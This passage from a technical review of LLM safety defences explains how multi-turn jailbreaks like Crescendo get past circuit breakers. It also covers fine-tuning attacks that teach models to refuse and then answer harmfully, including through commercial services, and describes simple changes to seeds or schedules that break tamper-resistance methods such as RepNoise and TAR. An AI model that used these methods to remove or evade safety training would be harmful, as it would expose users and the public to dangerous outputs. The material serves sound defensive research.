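The team first had a language model run Crescendo automatically, with up to ten turns and ten chances to step back and rephrase. Over ten harmful goals, the attack success rate was 64.2% on the ordinary model and 54.2% on the circuit-breaker version. Results varied a lot between goals. With circuit breakers, the rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. With at most 20 trials per goal, that rise could easily be due to chance. The automatic judge's verdicts also sometimes conflicted with the team's definition of success, so the team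 carried out five attacks by hand for its analysis of activations.

For each of these five, the team kept the final harmful response identical and changed only how much of the preceding conversation the model received. A small neural network then labelled the model's activations at each token of the response as harmful or ordinary. The team had trained this network on single-turn examples from the circuit-breaker training data, and it was more than 99% accurate on examples left out of its training.

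The share of tokens labelled harmful generally fell as the model received more of the conversation. In all but one case, it dropped sharply once the context included a second exchange. It rose again when the team replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing. The same words could therefore produce activations that looked harmful after a direct request but ordinary after a gradual approach.

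This is a problem for circuit breakers, because the rerouting may never take effect if a harmful answer produces ordinary-looking activations. In these five conversations, the model's internal representation of a harmful output depended on the prompt, contrary to what Zou and colleagues had argued.

But all five attacks succeeded, and without failed attacks for comparison, the results can't show that ordinary-looking activations caused the success. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the network may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness between its training examples and a Crescendo conversation.

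The team put the whole conversation into a single user message to test whether it matters who wrote the earlier replies. The labels hardly changed and the prompt generally still worked, so the models seem to have given no special weight to text marked as their own. The team then blocked the final response from drawing on the earlier replies. This raised the share of tokens labelled harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others, apparently because the user's messages were the main influence. The model's authorship seems to matter mostly because it saves the attacker from having to write the replies.

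### Separating conversation from adaptation

The human study differed from the automated attacks in several ways at once. Its testers held conversations, adapted to the model's replies and tried again after a failure, while the automated attacks used a single turn and default settings. About 92% of the testers' successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but the testers could use as many turns as they liked, so this doesn't show that they needed the extra ones. Li, Han and colleagues suggest limiting testers to one turn in a future experiment, and they advise against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks.

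Multi-turn attacks evidently don't need a person to run them. Automated Crescendo had a 54.2% success rate against circuit breakers, close to the human testers' 51.7%, although one figure covers ten goals and the other 240 requests.

Replaying recorded conversations tests a multi-turn attack without adaptation. Scale AI published 537 successful human attacks as a data set called MHJ. *TRACE* sent the recorded user messages, unchanged, to ordinary Llama-3.1-8B (2024), and they succeeded 68.0% of the time. This attack is static but carefully selected, because each conversation had already worked on another model.

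A third approach tests the same automated attacker with one turn and with several. In *AutoAdv* (2025), the attack success rate rose from 35% with one turn to 86% with five. The paper attributes the gain to the gradual build-up and the feedback from earlier replies, but five turns also give the attacker five attempts. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, so retrying could explain the whole gain, though it probably explains less because repeated attempts at a hard request tend to fail together. A fair test would also include five separate single-turn attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) makes the same point about multi-turn attacks in general, which may do better because of their prompts, their rules for when to retry or change direction, or a larger search budget.

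*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and found that these often worked as well as the originals or better. Together with the single-message test on Crescendo, this suggests that multiple turns help mainly while the attacker is still finding out what works, and that one message may be enough once a conversation has succeeded.

Adaptive attacks can also succeed without a conversation. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, using a trained attacker that rewrote its prompts. Either a conversation or a sufficiently adaptive prompt attack can therefore defeat circuit breakers. For latent adversarial training and DeRTa, the results from human attackers don't show how much of the success came from the conversation and how much from adaptation.

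The effect of conversation length is just as hard to isolate. *SafeDialBench* (2025) reports that safety scores stay stable for three or four turns and then fall sharply. But *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) points out that later turns usually bring stronger attacks as well as a longer context. To measure length alone, an experiment would have to put the same final request after different amounts of harmless conversation.

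### Training on single requests and on conversations

Some researchers claim that their later defences protect against multi-turn attacks without training on conversations. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed one such defence, DOOR, in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. It combines prefix-recovery training with a term that makes complete harmful answers less likely. They reported that it made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B (both 2024) more robust to prefilling, suffix and multi-turn attacks.

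*TRACE*, which proposes a rival method, trained Llama-3.1-8B (2024) with DOOR on 400 single-turn examples and then ran seven multi-turn attacks, two that replay fixed user messages and five that adapt to the model's replies. The average attack success rate was 61.3% with DOOR, 59.9% without it, and 59.3% with a version of DOOR that gives more weight to important refusal tokens. Combining prefix recovery with unlearning therefore gave this model essentially no protection against these multi-turn attacks.

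In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on conversations instead. They adapted 1,680 safe multi-turn dialogues from an existing data set to four established methods: fine-tuning on refusals, DPO, gradient ascent (which pushes down the probability of harmful answers) and circuit breakers. They also proposed X-Boundary, a variant of circuit breakers with an extra loss term. This term pushes the activations for refusals of harmful requests to right angles with those for helpful answers to harmless but sensitive questions.

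The next table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024). The first three columns are ASRs for multi-turn attacks, and the last two are refusal rates on harmless prompts.

| Training | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 19.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 57.3% |
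| DPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 41.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 35.3% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 28.7% |

Plain refusal fine-tuning did almost as well as circuit breakers against all three attacks, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the mechanism. The ActorAttack results may overstate the protection, because the same earlier paper introduced both that attack and the training dialogues. Much of the protection also came with indiscriminate refusal, and Lu and colleagues argue that a low ASR is unreliable when a model refuses this many harmless requests. X-Boundary avoided the increase in refusal rate on OR-Bench but still doubled the rate on PHTest.

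Later results suggest that X-Boundary's protection against multi-turn attacks depends on its training data. In the original tests, training with X-Boundary on data that included conversations cut ActorAttack's success rate from 58.5% to 16.5%. *TRACE* later trained Llama-3.1-8B with X-Boundary on its own 400 single-turn examples, and ActorAttack succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% on the original model. The two papers used different versions of Llama, and *TRACE* was promoting a rival method, but the difference is large.

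*X-Teaming* (2025) describes a much bigger training set of 30,695 conversations, built by running an automated multi-turn attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 and replacing the harmful replies with refusals. Even a set this large contains only the strategies its attacker used, so an attacker with a different approach could still reach conversation states that the training missed.

The *TRACE* method is a reason not to dismiss single-turn training. It gives more weight to tokens that lead into a refusal in the preferred safe responses. In the rejected harmful ones, it targets selected tokens together with their likely alternatives, so that the model can't switch to a different harmful wording. With the same 400 single-turn examples, it reduced the average multi-turn attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 27.1%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 5.5% to 17.2%.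 The X-Teaming attack still succeeded 54.0% of the time on average across the five models in the study.

These are the designers' own figures from October 2026, and one table appears to contain a copying error. All seven multi-turn results for the original Qwen-3.5-27B match those for the original Llama-3.1-8B to two decimal places.

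## Fine-tuning attacks on protection of the first tokens

An attacker with access to a company's fine-tuning service can retrain the model instead of searching for a prompt. Token-constrained fine-tuning is meant to defend against this by keeping the first response tokens close to the original model's. Qi and colleagues reported that it cut the success rate of a simple fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) from 88.9% to 4.6%. In a later test on the same model with the same defence, a different attack succeeded on 92.11% of requests.

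### A separate strength for each token

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the customer's example responses. For an example with request *x* and response *y*, the constrained version minimises this loss instead:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position *t*.

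The gradient shows what the constraint does. Let $r_t$ be the fraction inside the logarithm, which is the number of times likelier the token has become since training began. The gradient at position *t* is then the ordinary one multiplied by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start $r_t$ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The weight falls as the token becomes more likely. With a very small β, the weight falls so slowly that the loss behaves like ordinary fine-tuning. With a large β, the weight drops towards zero soon after the token's probability rises above its original value, and training has little further effect on that token.

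Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token 100 times more likely, its gradient falls to 18% of the ordinary one at β = 0.5, 0.02% at β = 2, and 77% at β = 0.1. The customer's data can therefore change the model almost freely from the sixth token on.

The constraint only resists increases above a token's original probability. If the probability has fallen below that level, the weight rises above 1, to a maximum of 2, and training restores the probability faster than usual.

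The team tried fine-tuning for three attacks and three harmless uses. The first attack trained the model on 100 harmful examples. The second, identity shifting, trained it to see itself as an obedient agent. The third added a backdoor, which makes the model harmful only when the request contains a trigger. The table gives ASRs after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT (2024).

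| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma-1.1, ordinary | Gemma-1.1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Chat summaries (harmless) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries (harmless) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
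| GSM8K maths problems (harmless) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Models trained with constrained fine-tuning learned the harmless tasks nearly as well as those trained with ordinary fine-tuning, except on GSM8K. On that task, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller.

### Where the harm has to enter

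The design is based on the team's finding that training on harmful examples changes a chat model's predictions most at the first few tokens of a response. The gradients were also much larger at those tokens than at later ones.

Constraining the first tokens is enough only if a harmful response has to begin by complying. An ordinary chat model that begins with a refusal usually keeps refusing, but this depends on how the model continues text, which fine-tuning can change. An attacker can train the model to refuse and then help anyway, which mainly requires changing the later tokens, and the loss barely constrains those.

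### Harmful answers that follow a refusal

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, built an attack on this idea. It trains a model to treat a refusal as a preamble to the answer. Let *R* mean that the response opens with a refusal and *H* that it contains a harmful answer. For a harmful request *x*, the probability of a harmful answer splits into two parts:

$$P(H\mid x)=P(H\mid R,x)\,P(R\mid x)+P(H\mid \neg R,x)\,P(\neg R\mid x)$$

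A model can comply with a harmful request after a refusal or without one. Earlier attacks mostly made refusals rarer, which increases harmful compliance without a refusal. The new attack leaves refusals common and raises $P(H\mid R,x)$, the probability of harmful compliance after a refusal.

The team measured these quantities on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) after several kinds of fine-tuning, each using up to 5,000 examples. To estimate the two conditional probabilities, they forced the model to start its response either with or without a refusal. The table's "recombined" column shows the result of putting the measured values back into the formula.

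| Fine-tuning | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after forced refusal | Harmful after forced non-refusal | Harmful overall, recombined | Harmful overall, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Compliant openings | 13.0% | 3.0% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 56.0% |
| Identity shifting | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmful examples | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
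| Refuse, then answer | 85.7% | 65.0% | 87.3% | 68.2% | 56.0% |

The last row supports the team's account. The model still opened with a refusal 85.7% of the time, but a forced refusal now led to a harmful answer in 65% of cases, up from 3.7%.

The parts don't recombine exactly, though. For the new attack, 0.65 × 0.857 + 0.873 × 0.143 is about 0.68, well above the measured 56%. This is probably because forced openings cover every request, while a model generating its own opening may comply mainly with the milder ones and may refuse in words that lead less readily to an answer. The training on compliant openings shows the same gap. If its 3% figure is right, the model's own non-refusals led to harm only about 64% of the time, compared with 86.3% for forced ones.

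The row for harmful examples also counts against the token-constrained loss. After fine-tuning on those examples, the model gave a harmful answer 78% of the time even when it was forced to begin with a refusal. With this much harmful data, the damage extended well past the first tokens, although the data was not designed to have that effect.

Kazdan and colleagues tested two defences that directly control the start of a response. In the first, the original safe model writes the first 15 tokens and the fine-tuned model continues. In the second, the researchers put a stock refusal at the start of every response to a harmful request. A provider couldn't do this reliably without a perfect detector of harmful requests, but the test shows what happens if the opening is always safe.

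On Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B (both 2024), forced refusal cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the compliant-opening and identity-shifting attacks to between 3% and 14%. The new attack still had an ASR of 29% on Gemma-2-9B. Forced refusal raised its ASR from 56% to 65% on Llama-3-8B and from 66% to 74% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 (2023), because the defence supplied the refusal that the model had learned to continue from. When the safe model wrote the opening instead, the new attack's ASR was 29% on Gemma, 48% on Llama and 60% on Mistral.

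The attack also worked on commercial models through their fine-tuning services, and cost about $85 on OpenAI's. The attack success rate rose from 8.6% to 57% on GPT-4o (2024) and from 1.3% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they understood the vulnerability.

These experiments tested forced openings and an output filter, not the token-constrained loss. The loss would probably slow the part of training that teaches the model to open with a refusal, because the original model rarely refuses ordinary requests and the constraint makes it harder to raise the probability of that refusal. It would do little to limit what the model learns to write after the fifth token.

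### Direct tests of the loss

*Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, October 2025) reports the clearest direct test. Its attack first trains the model on a few refusals until it refuses everything, then trains it to answer ordinary questions again, which also removes its refusals of harmful requests. With ten questions, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.57% on undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) and 92.11% with the token-constrained loss in both stages. Without the first stage, the undefended ASR was only 4.42%, so training on the ordinary answers alone does little damage.

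Xie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A model that has memorised one answer is very sensitive to small changes in its weights, and its gradients from harmless and harmful examples point in similar directions. Training on harmless examples can then remove refusals in general.

The loss should resist the first stage, since the original model would rarely refuse an ordinary question. But its weight never reaches zero, and Xie and colleagues say that intense, repeated training overcomes the resistance. They expect little resistance in the second stage, because the customer's data trains the model towards openings that the original model also favours. The weight formula implies that the loss would even speed up the updates that remove the refusals, because the overfitted model gives those openings a lower probability than the original did, which pushes the weight above 1.

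This is one result on one model, from a team promoting an attack. They report no control showing that their version of the loss still stopped plain harmful examples, so their implementation may be faulty. They also found that the identity-shifting attack is fragile, since shuffling its ten examples cut its ASR on undefended Llama-2-7B from 78% to 8% in the worst case. That drop is about as large as the one Qi and colleagues had obtained with their defence.

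Li, Wang and Li (2025) also attacked the loss directly in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* and reported attack success rates above 95% on three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

Sel and colleagues compared the token-constrained loss with their own method, which holds the model close to its earlier behaviour wherever it would probably have backtracked. They trained Gemma 2 9B (2024) to backtrack, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples using each method. With the token-constrained loss, the ASR on Harmful HEx-PHI was 5.3% without a prefill, close to the original 4.6% for Llama-2, and 80.3% with one. With their own method, it was 3.3% without a prefill and 7.7% with one.

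Before this fine-tuning, the same model had failed on only 5.7% of prefilled requests. The constrained training loss preserved the refusal at the start of the response but not the ability to recover later. It was designed only to do the former, and an ordinary Gemma 2 9B failed on 61.0% of prefilled requests. The comparison doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the constraint slowed the decline in the model's ability to recover.

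The broadest comparison is in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), who also propose a rival method. They used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. The next table gives ASRs on HarmBench, judged by Llama Guard 3. SST-2 is a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, and AG News is a set of news stories to sort by topic. All four models date from 2024.

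| Model | Ordinary task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Token-constrained loss | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SST-2 | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AG News | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GSM8K | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% |
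| Gemma-2-9B-IT | GSM8K | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The loss lowered the ASR in every row, but the ASRs were still far above the 2% to 11% in the original attack results. Nobody had adapted this attack to the defence. It mixed harmful examples from AdvBench with ordinary training data. The larger number of harmful examples may matter, given what Kazdan and colleagues found about how deep such training goes.

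The ASR also depends on the choice of test requests. On StrongREJECT, the constrained Qwen model from the first row had an ASR of only 10.9%. But fine-tuning had not improved its mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 56.0%, compared with 56.6% before fine-tuning and 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The constrained Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 models, by contrast, scored slightly higher than the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, so the constraint's effect on usefulness varies a lot between models.

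### Prefix recovery after harmless fine-tuning

A customer can also undo deep alignment unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed checking responses partway through, fine-tuned a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) with prefix-recovery training on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. After 50 steps, the model's refusal rate under a 100-token prefill had fallen from 90% to 10%.

Qi and colleagues reported that their prefix-recovery model lost less safety under harmless fine-tuning than ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat did. The two findings are compatible because an ordinary chat model has almost no ability to recover from a 100-token prefix and so has little to lose, while a prefix-recovery model can lose most of that ability and still refuse direct requests well. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on AG News with no harmful data raised the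 HarmBench attack success rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%. A provider who checks a fine-tuned model with direct requests could therefore miss the lost ability to recover.

Zhang and colleagues' probe was much more durable than the rival method they tested. It still caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, and about 90% on Gemma-2 after training on harmful examples. Their comparison may favor their own method, but the difference makes sense because the probe doesn't depend on the model's willingness to refuse.

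No test covered here combines prefix-recovery training with the token-constrained loss. The closest evidence is the 80.3% result from Sel and colleagues, which suggests that constraining the first five tokens would not protect recovery at the hundredth token.

### Constraining particular words

Wang and colleagues also keep some predictions from changing, but choose them by token instead of position. To find these tokens, they have a chat model answer harmful questions safely, then compare its predictions with the base model's at every step. The safety tokens are the 50 whose probability the chat model raises most on average. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide".

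To test whether these tokens matter, the team changed their scores in the base Qwen model during generation. Boosting all 50 cut the ASR on JailbreakBench from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens gave 35.0%. But the boost multiplied each token's odds by about 150 at every step, which could ruin any answer. Blocking the tokens is the more informative test. It raised the ASR only to 41.5%, so most of the model's safe responses evidently didn't depend on them.

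The new method, called PACT, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in S}p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Here *S* is the set of safety tokens, *T* is the length of the response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution $p_t$ over the safety tokens comes from the original model, with more weight on the tokens that scored highest, and $q_t$ comes from the model being trained. The penalty applies at every position in the response, including those after the fifth token.

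When a training example is harmful, the original model has to predict the next token after the start of a harmful answer. Like any shallowly aligned model, it tends to continue the answer, which would make it a poor guide to safe behaviour. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions, which the original model makes from the response without the request. It gives these predictions more weight when the model in training seems less certain which safety token to use.

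This correction seems to matter more than the choice of tokens. On AG News with 10% harmful data, a penalty over the whole vocabulary left a HarmBench ASR of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens gave 69.0%, and weighting those tokens gave 51.5%. Adding the correction, which uses predictions made without the request, lowered the ASR to 10.5%. A final step, which reduces the correction later in the response, raised it to 13.5%. The method needs about 1.6 times the training time and 1.8 times the memory of ordinary fine-tuning.

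In a stress test on Qwen2.5-7B, the team raised the share of harmful data to 30%, and the HarmBench attack success rate (ASR) was 11.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, they added persuasive jailbreak prompts to the training data, and the ASR was 1.5%, compared with 95.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. When they then placed a fixed refusal before that material, so that harmful content could follow the refusal, the ASR rose to 5.5%, compared with 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

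The last test targets the known weakness of protecting the first tokens, and PACT handled it well. But the test is an adaptive attack only on the older loss, because the team fixed the data in advance and did not choose or optimise it against PACT's safety tokens or correction. Tramèr and colleagues had criticised the same shortcut in evaluations of image classifiers.

An attacker who knew the method could look for training data that changes the model's answers but keeps the 50 tokens in their usual proportions. If both distributions in the penalty add up to 1 over those tokens, as they do in the standard form of this measure, training could make all 50 less likely without increasing the penalty. The two-stage overfitting attack would also be an obvious test, because its second stage trains the model on answers that the original model would also give.

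## Larger fine-tuning budgets and changed training objectives

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it with any data and loss function, so token-constrained fine-tuning can't protect it. Several groups have therefore tried to build resistance to harmful fine-tuning into the weights before release. The RepNoise and TAR papers, both from 2024, reported that their protection survived training on thousands of harmful examples or for thousands of steps. An outside team then broke both defenses with changes as simple as a new random seed.

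### Noise, simulated attacks and self-destruction

Let $L_h(\theta)$ be the harmful loss, which is low when a model with weights θ writes harmful answers, and $L_c(\theta)$ the ability loss, which is low when the model is coherent and useful. An attacker needs both to be low, since a harmful model is of little use if it can no longer write sensible text. A defence can interfere with either loss.

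RepNoise (representation noising) tries to leave harmful fine-tuning nothing to work with. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, summarise defences of this type with the loss

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta\,L_h(\theta)+\alpha\,R(\theta)$$

The first term is an ordinary loss for safe and useful answers, and the second makes harmful answers unlikely. For RepNoise, *R* measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, and α and β are weights. Circuit breakers also move these activations, but RepNoise is meant to remove the harmful information altogether, so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model again.

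TAR (tampering attack resistance), introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates an attacker during training. It repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps, then adjusts the original so that the attacked copy behaves better. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the objective compactly as

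$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{ret}}(\theta)$$

Here *a* is an attack drawn from the simulated set $\mathcal{A}$, and *a*(θ) is the model's weights after that attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked model behaves harmfully, and $L_{\text{ret}}$ preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

Self-destructing defences let the harmful training succeed but try to make it wreck the model. The central term in SEAM (2025) is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

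$$\cos\big(\nabla L_h(\theta),\,\nabla L_c(\theta)\big)$$

Training pushes this towards −1, so that lowering the harmful loss raises the ability loss. Two other methods from 2025 have the same goal. CTRAP trains the model to output a fixed error token on ordinary text after a simulated harmful step. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this training will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

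### Budget, settings and objective

Attackers can change the budget, the optimiser settings and the objective of a fine-tuning run, and researchers often change several of these at once. The budget is the amount of data and the number of training steps. The settings include the learning rate (the size of each update), its schedule, the order of the data, and whether the attacker updates all the weights or uses LoRA, which trains a small add-on. The objective is the loss the attacker minimises. The kind of data is part of the objective, because the loss is an average over the data.

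A defence that fails only against a much larger fine-tuning budget still increases the resources an attack requires, while one that fails when the attacker changes the random seed or training schedule barely does so. If a defence fails under a different training objective, its designers may have assumed the wrong goal for the attacker when they tested it.

### Rerunning the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

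Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the outside test, reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which first appeared in December 2024. The team came from Princeton and Google, included some of the researchers who had coined the term "shallow safety alignment", and proposed no rival defence. It used only fine-tuning, which the original threat models allowed, to attack the models that the defences' designers had released.

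RepNoise's designers reported that their version of Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code didn't shuffle the examples, so every run gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. The original results fell within the range of these runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. When they also replaced the designers' training code with a widely used library, the attack worked more consistently and RepNoise gave no protection. These changes affected only the settings, apart from slight differences in which tokens counted towards the loss.

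The main TAR model was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) trained to forget biology relevant to weapons. The test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The TAR abstract reports that attackers couldn't remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and the designers also claimed resistance at up to 5,000. In the designers' tests of three attacks, two failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When the later team repeated these attacks over five seeds, each exceeded 60% at least once, close to the original Llama model's accuracy.

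Changing the learning-rate schedule made recovery reliable instead of occasional. With the original settings, the first few gradients were very large and the training loss spiked, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Starting with a lower learning rate avoided the spike. TAR therefore seems to have worked partly by making the attacker's optimiser unstable, much as some image-classifier defences had worked by making gradients less useful to attackers. TAR's designers had already found that LoRA largely broke the defence, but they didn't emphasise this in their security claims.

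Some of the knowledge was available without any attack. An earlier TAR model scored near 25% when the team used the benchmark's plain format and took the model's preferred answer letter. When the team put the same questions in Llama-3's chat template and had GPT-4o or human readers extract the answers from the model's free text, accuracy rose above 45%. The designers' second version fixed this problem but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

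Changing the data, and therefore the objective, also undid both defences. Training TAR on text that its designers had wanted the model to retain largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions. For RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples was enough to largely restore harmful answers. Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that unrelated data couldn't have brought the information back if it had been removed. This seems right, and it explains why modest changes worked so well, since the attacker only had to recover access to information still in the model.

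The original TAR evaluation used 28 simulated adversaries, but for biology, 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. The designers reported the average result, whereas an attacker would use whichever one worked best.

Attackers don't always need fine-tuning either. Kuo and colleagues, who propose an addition to such defences, trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024). Removing a refusal direction from the weights raised the attack success rate on the BeaverTails set of harmful requests from 5% to 26% for TAR and from 2% to 73% for SEAM.

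### Rewarding retained ability

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences, including RepNoise, TAR and SEAM. They argue that the designers had all assumed an attacker who minimises only the harmful loss and checks the model's ability afterwards. A real attacker can include ability in the objective:

$$L_h(\theta)+\lambda\,L_c(\theta)$$

An example with invented numbers shows why adding the ability loss to the attacker's objective could defeat a self-destructing defence. Suppose that the gradients of the harmful loss and the ability loss each have length 1, and that the cosine between them is −0.8. To a first approximation, a small step against the harmful gradient with learning rate η lowers the harmful loss by η and raises the ability loss by 0.8η. If the attacker instead steps against the sum of the two gradients, both losses fall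 by 0.2η. The attack is five times slower, but it no longer damages the model's abilities. Only a cosine of exactly −1 would rule out every small step that lowers both losses.

The team attacked six of the 15 defences: CTRAP, SDD, Vaccine, Booster, VAA and Unlearn-Smooth. Vaccine trains the model to stay safe while its activations are disturbed, and Booster penalises the progress a model makes towards harmful behaviour in one simulated training step. VAA gives more weight to the safety examples that fine-tuning tends to erase, and Unlearn-Smooth looks for weights that can change slightly without undoing the forgetting. The team tested Unlearn-Smooth on a single released model and the other five defences on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025).

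The share of harmful responses rose in every case, by between 0.20 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while average scores on general benchmarks rarely fell by more than 0.02. The 0.74 increase, for Unlearn-Smooth, is the least convincing because that model's average benchmark score also rose by 0.26. The model evidently performed poorly before the attack, so some of the increase may reflect a recovered ability to answer anything at all. For VAA on Qwen3-8B, the share of harmful responses rose by an average of 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.29 over three seeds, so the result depended heavily on the random seed.

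These figures also can't establish that the new objective broke the defences, because they compare each model with itself before the attack, not with the same model after an equally long attack on the harmful loss alone. In a second experiment, the team kept the harmful-only objective and changed only the learning-rate schedule, starting with large updates and then making smaller ones. Against SDD, this raised harmful responses by 0.64 to 0.71, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for the combined objective. Changing the schedule was therefore about as effective against SDD as changing the objective, although it reduced Llama-3.1's general ability more.

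### More training on the same objective

The paper's newest version, retitled *A Few Steps Further*, reports a different experiment. The attacker minimises only the harmful loss, with no reward for retained ability, and trains for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. Zloczower and colleagues ran this attack at three learning rates on six defended versions of each of four models, for a total of 72 runs, and on undefended models for comparison. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 in the defended runs, though Zephyr with VAA was an exception.

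The new experiment tests the training budget and reaches a simpler conclusion than the first version's: many of these defences fail if the attacker trains for longer, even without a specially designed objective. The combined objective may still make an attack faster or preserve more of the model's ability, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The 0.372 isn't comparable to the earlier range of 0.20 to 0.74. The first version used HarmBench's classifier to count harmful responses, while the newest averages a graded score between 0 and 1. The team also replaced the released Unlearn-Smooth model, which was trained to forget hazardous knowledge, with models it had trained itself for safety.

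Neither version tested its attack on RepNoise, TAR or SEAM. The first version claims that its attack covers all three, but it infers this from the similarity between their losses and those of the defences it did test. The evidence against RepNoise and TAR still comes from the durability study, and no published work has yet tested SEAM against either of these fine-tuning attacks.

### PATCHER's stronger simulated attacker

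PATCHER, from June 2026, keeps TAR's idea of a simulated attacker but gives that attacker more time. TAR has to simulate a new attack for each update to the defended model, so long attacks soon become too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes running one long attack, recording the total change it makes to the weights, and reusing that change many times. If δ is the recorded change, the defender minimises

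$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

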